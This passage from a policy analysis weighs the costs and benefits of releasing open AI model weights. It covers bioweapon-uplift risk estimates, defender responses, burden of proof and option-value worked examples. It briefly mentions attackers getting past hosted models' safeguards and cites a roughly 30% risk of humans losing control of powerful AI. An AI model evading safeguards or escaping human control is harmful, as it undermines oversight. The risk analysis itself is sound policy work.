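*When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gives a much higher estimate specifically for open weights. It puts the expected deaths from open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons at around 100,000 a year. The calculation starts from the roughly 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and an increase of "somewhat more than 0.1%" in the annual chance of such a pandemic. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or a substantial allowance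 for worse pandemics.

| Source | What changes | Annual chance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Righetti and colleagues | AI matches top virologists at troubleshooting | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Novices' laboratory success rises from 5% to 25% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | AI helps graduates with laboratory work and planning; lone attackers only | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Eleven reviewers of Righetti's model | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
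| LessWrong post | Open models of this ability, against well-protected hosted ones | Not given | Over 0.1 points higher |

The agreement between Righetti and the reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers read a draft of the estimates first. Their answers also grew less certain later in the chain of estimates. The range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people and a factor of a thousand for expected deaths.

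The first four rows describe what AI adds, regardless of who controls the weights. The last row compares open models with a world that has no open models of similar ability. Open models that capable probably exist now, since the post was a response to Claude Opus 4, and by June 2026 an open model roughly matched the much later GPT-5.2.

### From AI in general to one release

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use the best AI without restriction. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker actually gets that access, and with this factor the formula can describe a release. Let a be the chance that an attacker could get equally good help anyway, from an older open model or by getting past a hosted model's safeguards. If the release makes such help certain, its effect on the success rate is

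(1 − a) × (success rate with help − success rate without it).

In the example with ten attempts, full access added 0.042 successes a year. If 90% of attackers could already get that help elsewhere, the release would add only 0.0042. If 20% could, it would add about 0.034. A raw base model would add less until someone adapted it.

### Defences that respond

Defenders can download the weights too. Suppose a release raises the success rate of attacks on companies from 10% to 12%. Half the companies then use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses, which makes attacks on them 30% less likely to succeed. The average success rate is then 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 8.4% = 10.2%, so the fixes have cancelled nine-tenths of the increase. If they had made attacks on those companies more than a third less likely to succeed, the release would have made companies safer on average.

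Defenders also have substitutes for the released weights. If a company would have found the same flaws with a hosted model, the analyst should not credit the release with the repairs. Base weights might matter most to defenders who want to train a model on confidential code that they cannot send to a provider.

How quickly attackers and defenders adopt a model can determine whether its release raises or lowers the success rate of attacks. If attackers adopt it at once and defenders take six months, attacks might succeed 12% of the time for the first half-year and 9% afterwards. The first-year average would be 10.5%, which is higher than without the release, but from the second year the rate would be lower. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster, which makes their estimates more plausible for the months after a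 release than for later years. None of the estimates in the table subtracts the harm that defenders prevent by using the same weights.

Biology has fewer quick fixes than software. Software companies can send out an update overnight, but a new vaccine takes much longer to reach people. DNA screening could block attackers whichever model they used, but Harvard's Belfer Center points out that US rules do not bind all private suppliers. If full screening stopped half of all attempts, it would also halve the extra harm from a release. The calculation should also include the cost of such measures. If a release causes no extra fraud because banks spend $50 million on new defences, that spending is still a cost of the release.

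### Evidence of harm or evidence of safety

Because these estimates are so uncertain, the decision to restrict a model depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentator argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The commentator concedes that developers may be unable to withdraw a dangerous model, but argues that restriction would leave users dependent on a few companies whose models they cannot inspect or adapt. He or she would accept outside testing before release. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lends this position some support because it found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods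 and transparency.

Özcan and colleagues would instead tie the degree of openness to "demonstrated safety and contextual risk", and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse. They want the evidence before the release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

It can be impossible to prove either that a release causes harm or that it is safe. In the example with ten attempts, a trial would need about 10,600 people in each arm to detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.42%. Insisting on proof could therefore leave a real risk unproven or block a harmless model indefinitely, depending on which side has to provide it. The burden of proof then decides the outcome, regardless of how large the harm or the benefit might be.

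To compare the deaths with the benefits of open weights, the LessWrong post values each life at $1 million to $10 million. At that value, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually, and the post argues that the ordinary benefits of open weights probably couldn't match this. It still concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the risk of humans losing control of far more powerful AI. The post estimates that risk at roughly 30%. Its conclusion would change if companies gave safety researchers better access to hosted models, if the risk of losing control seemed well managed, or if the open models could greatly speed up AI research. For readers who think that risk is small, the same estimate of deaths would support the opposite conclusion.

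### When waiting is worth the cost

Economists use the term quasi-option value for the gain from delaying an irreversible decision to learn something new first. *Option value an introductory guide*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone deciding whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it.

Suppose a release would bring society $60 million in benefits, with an 80% chance of $20 million in harm and a 20% chance of $200 million. A study could show which level of harm to expect, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $55 million.

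| Choice | Net value if harm is low | Net value if harm is high | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $40 million | −$140 million | $4 million |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study first, release only if harm is low | $35 million | 0 | $28 million |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so an analyst who compared it only with never releasing would approve it. Waiting for the study is worth $24 million more, because the study's results prevent the release in the one case where releasing would do great damage.

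Waiting for the study can be better than releasing now even if the study often misses high harm. Suppose it detects high harm only 36% of the time, which is the laboratory trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth about $8 million, still twice as much as releasing now. Some other changes to the assumptions make releasing now the better choice.

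| Change to the example | Release now | Study first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $28 million | Study |
| The chance of high harm is 50% | −$50 million | $17.5 million | Study |
| The chance of high harm is 2% | $36.4 million | $34.3 million | Release |
| High harm is $50 million | $34 million | $29 million | Release |
| The study reveals nothing | $4 million | 0 | Release |
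| Delay costs $40 million in benefits | $4 million | 0 | Release |
| The developer can withdraw the model after a tenth of the benefit and harm | $29.2 million | $28 million | Release |

The last row describes a hosted model with the same benefits and harms as open weights, but its developer can learn from the release and withdraw the model. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for open weights, even if they are no more dangerous.

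Waiting also achieves little if a rival is certain to publish equivalent weights next week, unless a government can delay both releases. The $60 million must cover the benefit to everyone. A developer that counts only its own revenue, and not the harm to others, will find waiting too expensive in nearly every row.

Information has no value if no possible result would change the decision. Suppose a developer has already published the tuned version, and releasing the base version would bring researchers another $2 million in benefits while adding between $0.1 million and $1 million of harm. Releasing it is better even at the upper estimate of harm, so a costly trial of the base version would waste money. If the developer had suppressed dangerous knowledge only in the tuned version, the upper estimate might be $50 million, and testing the base weights first could be well worth the delay.
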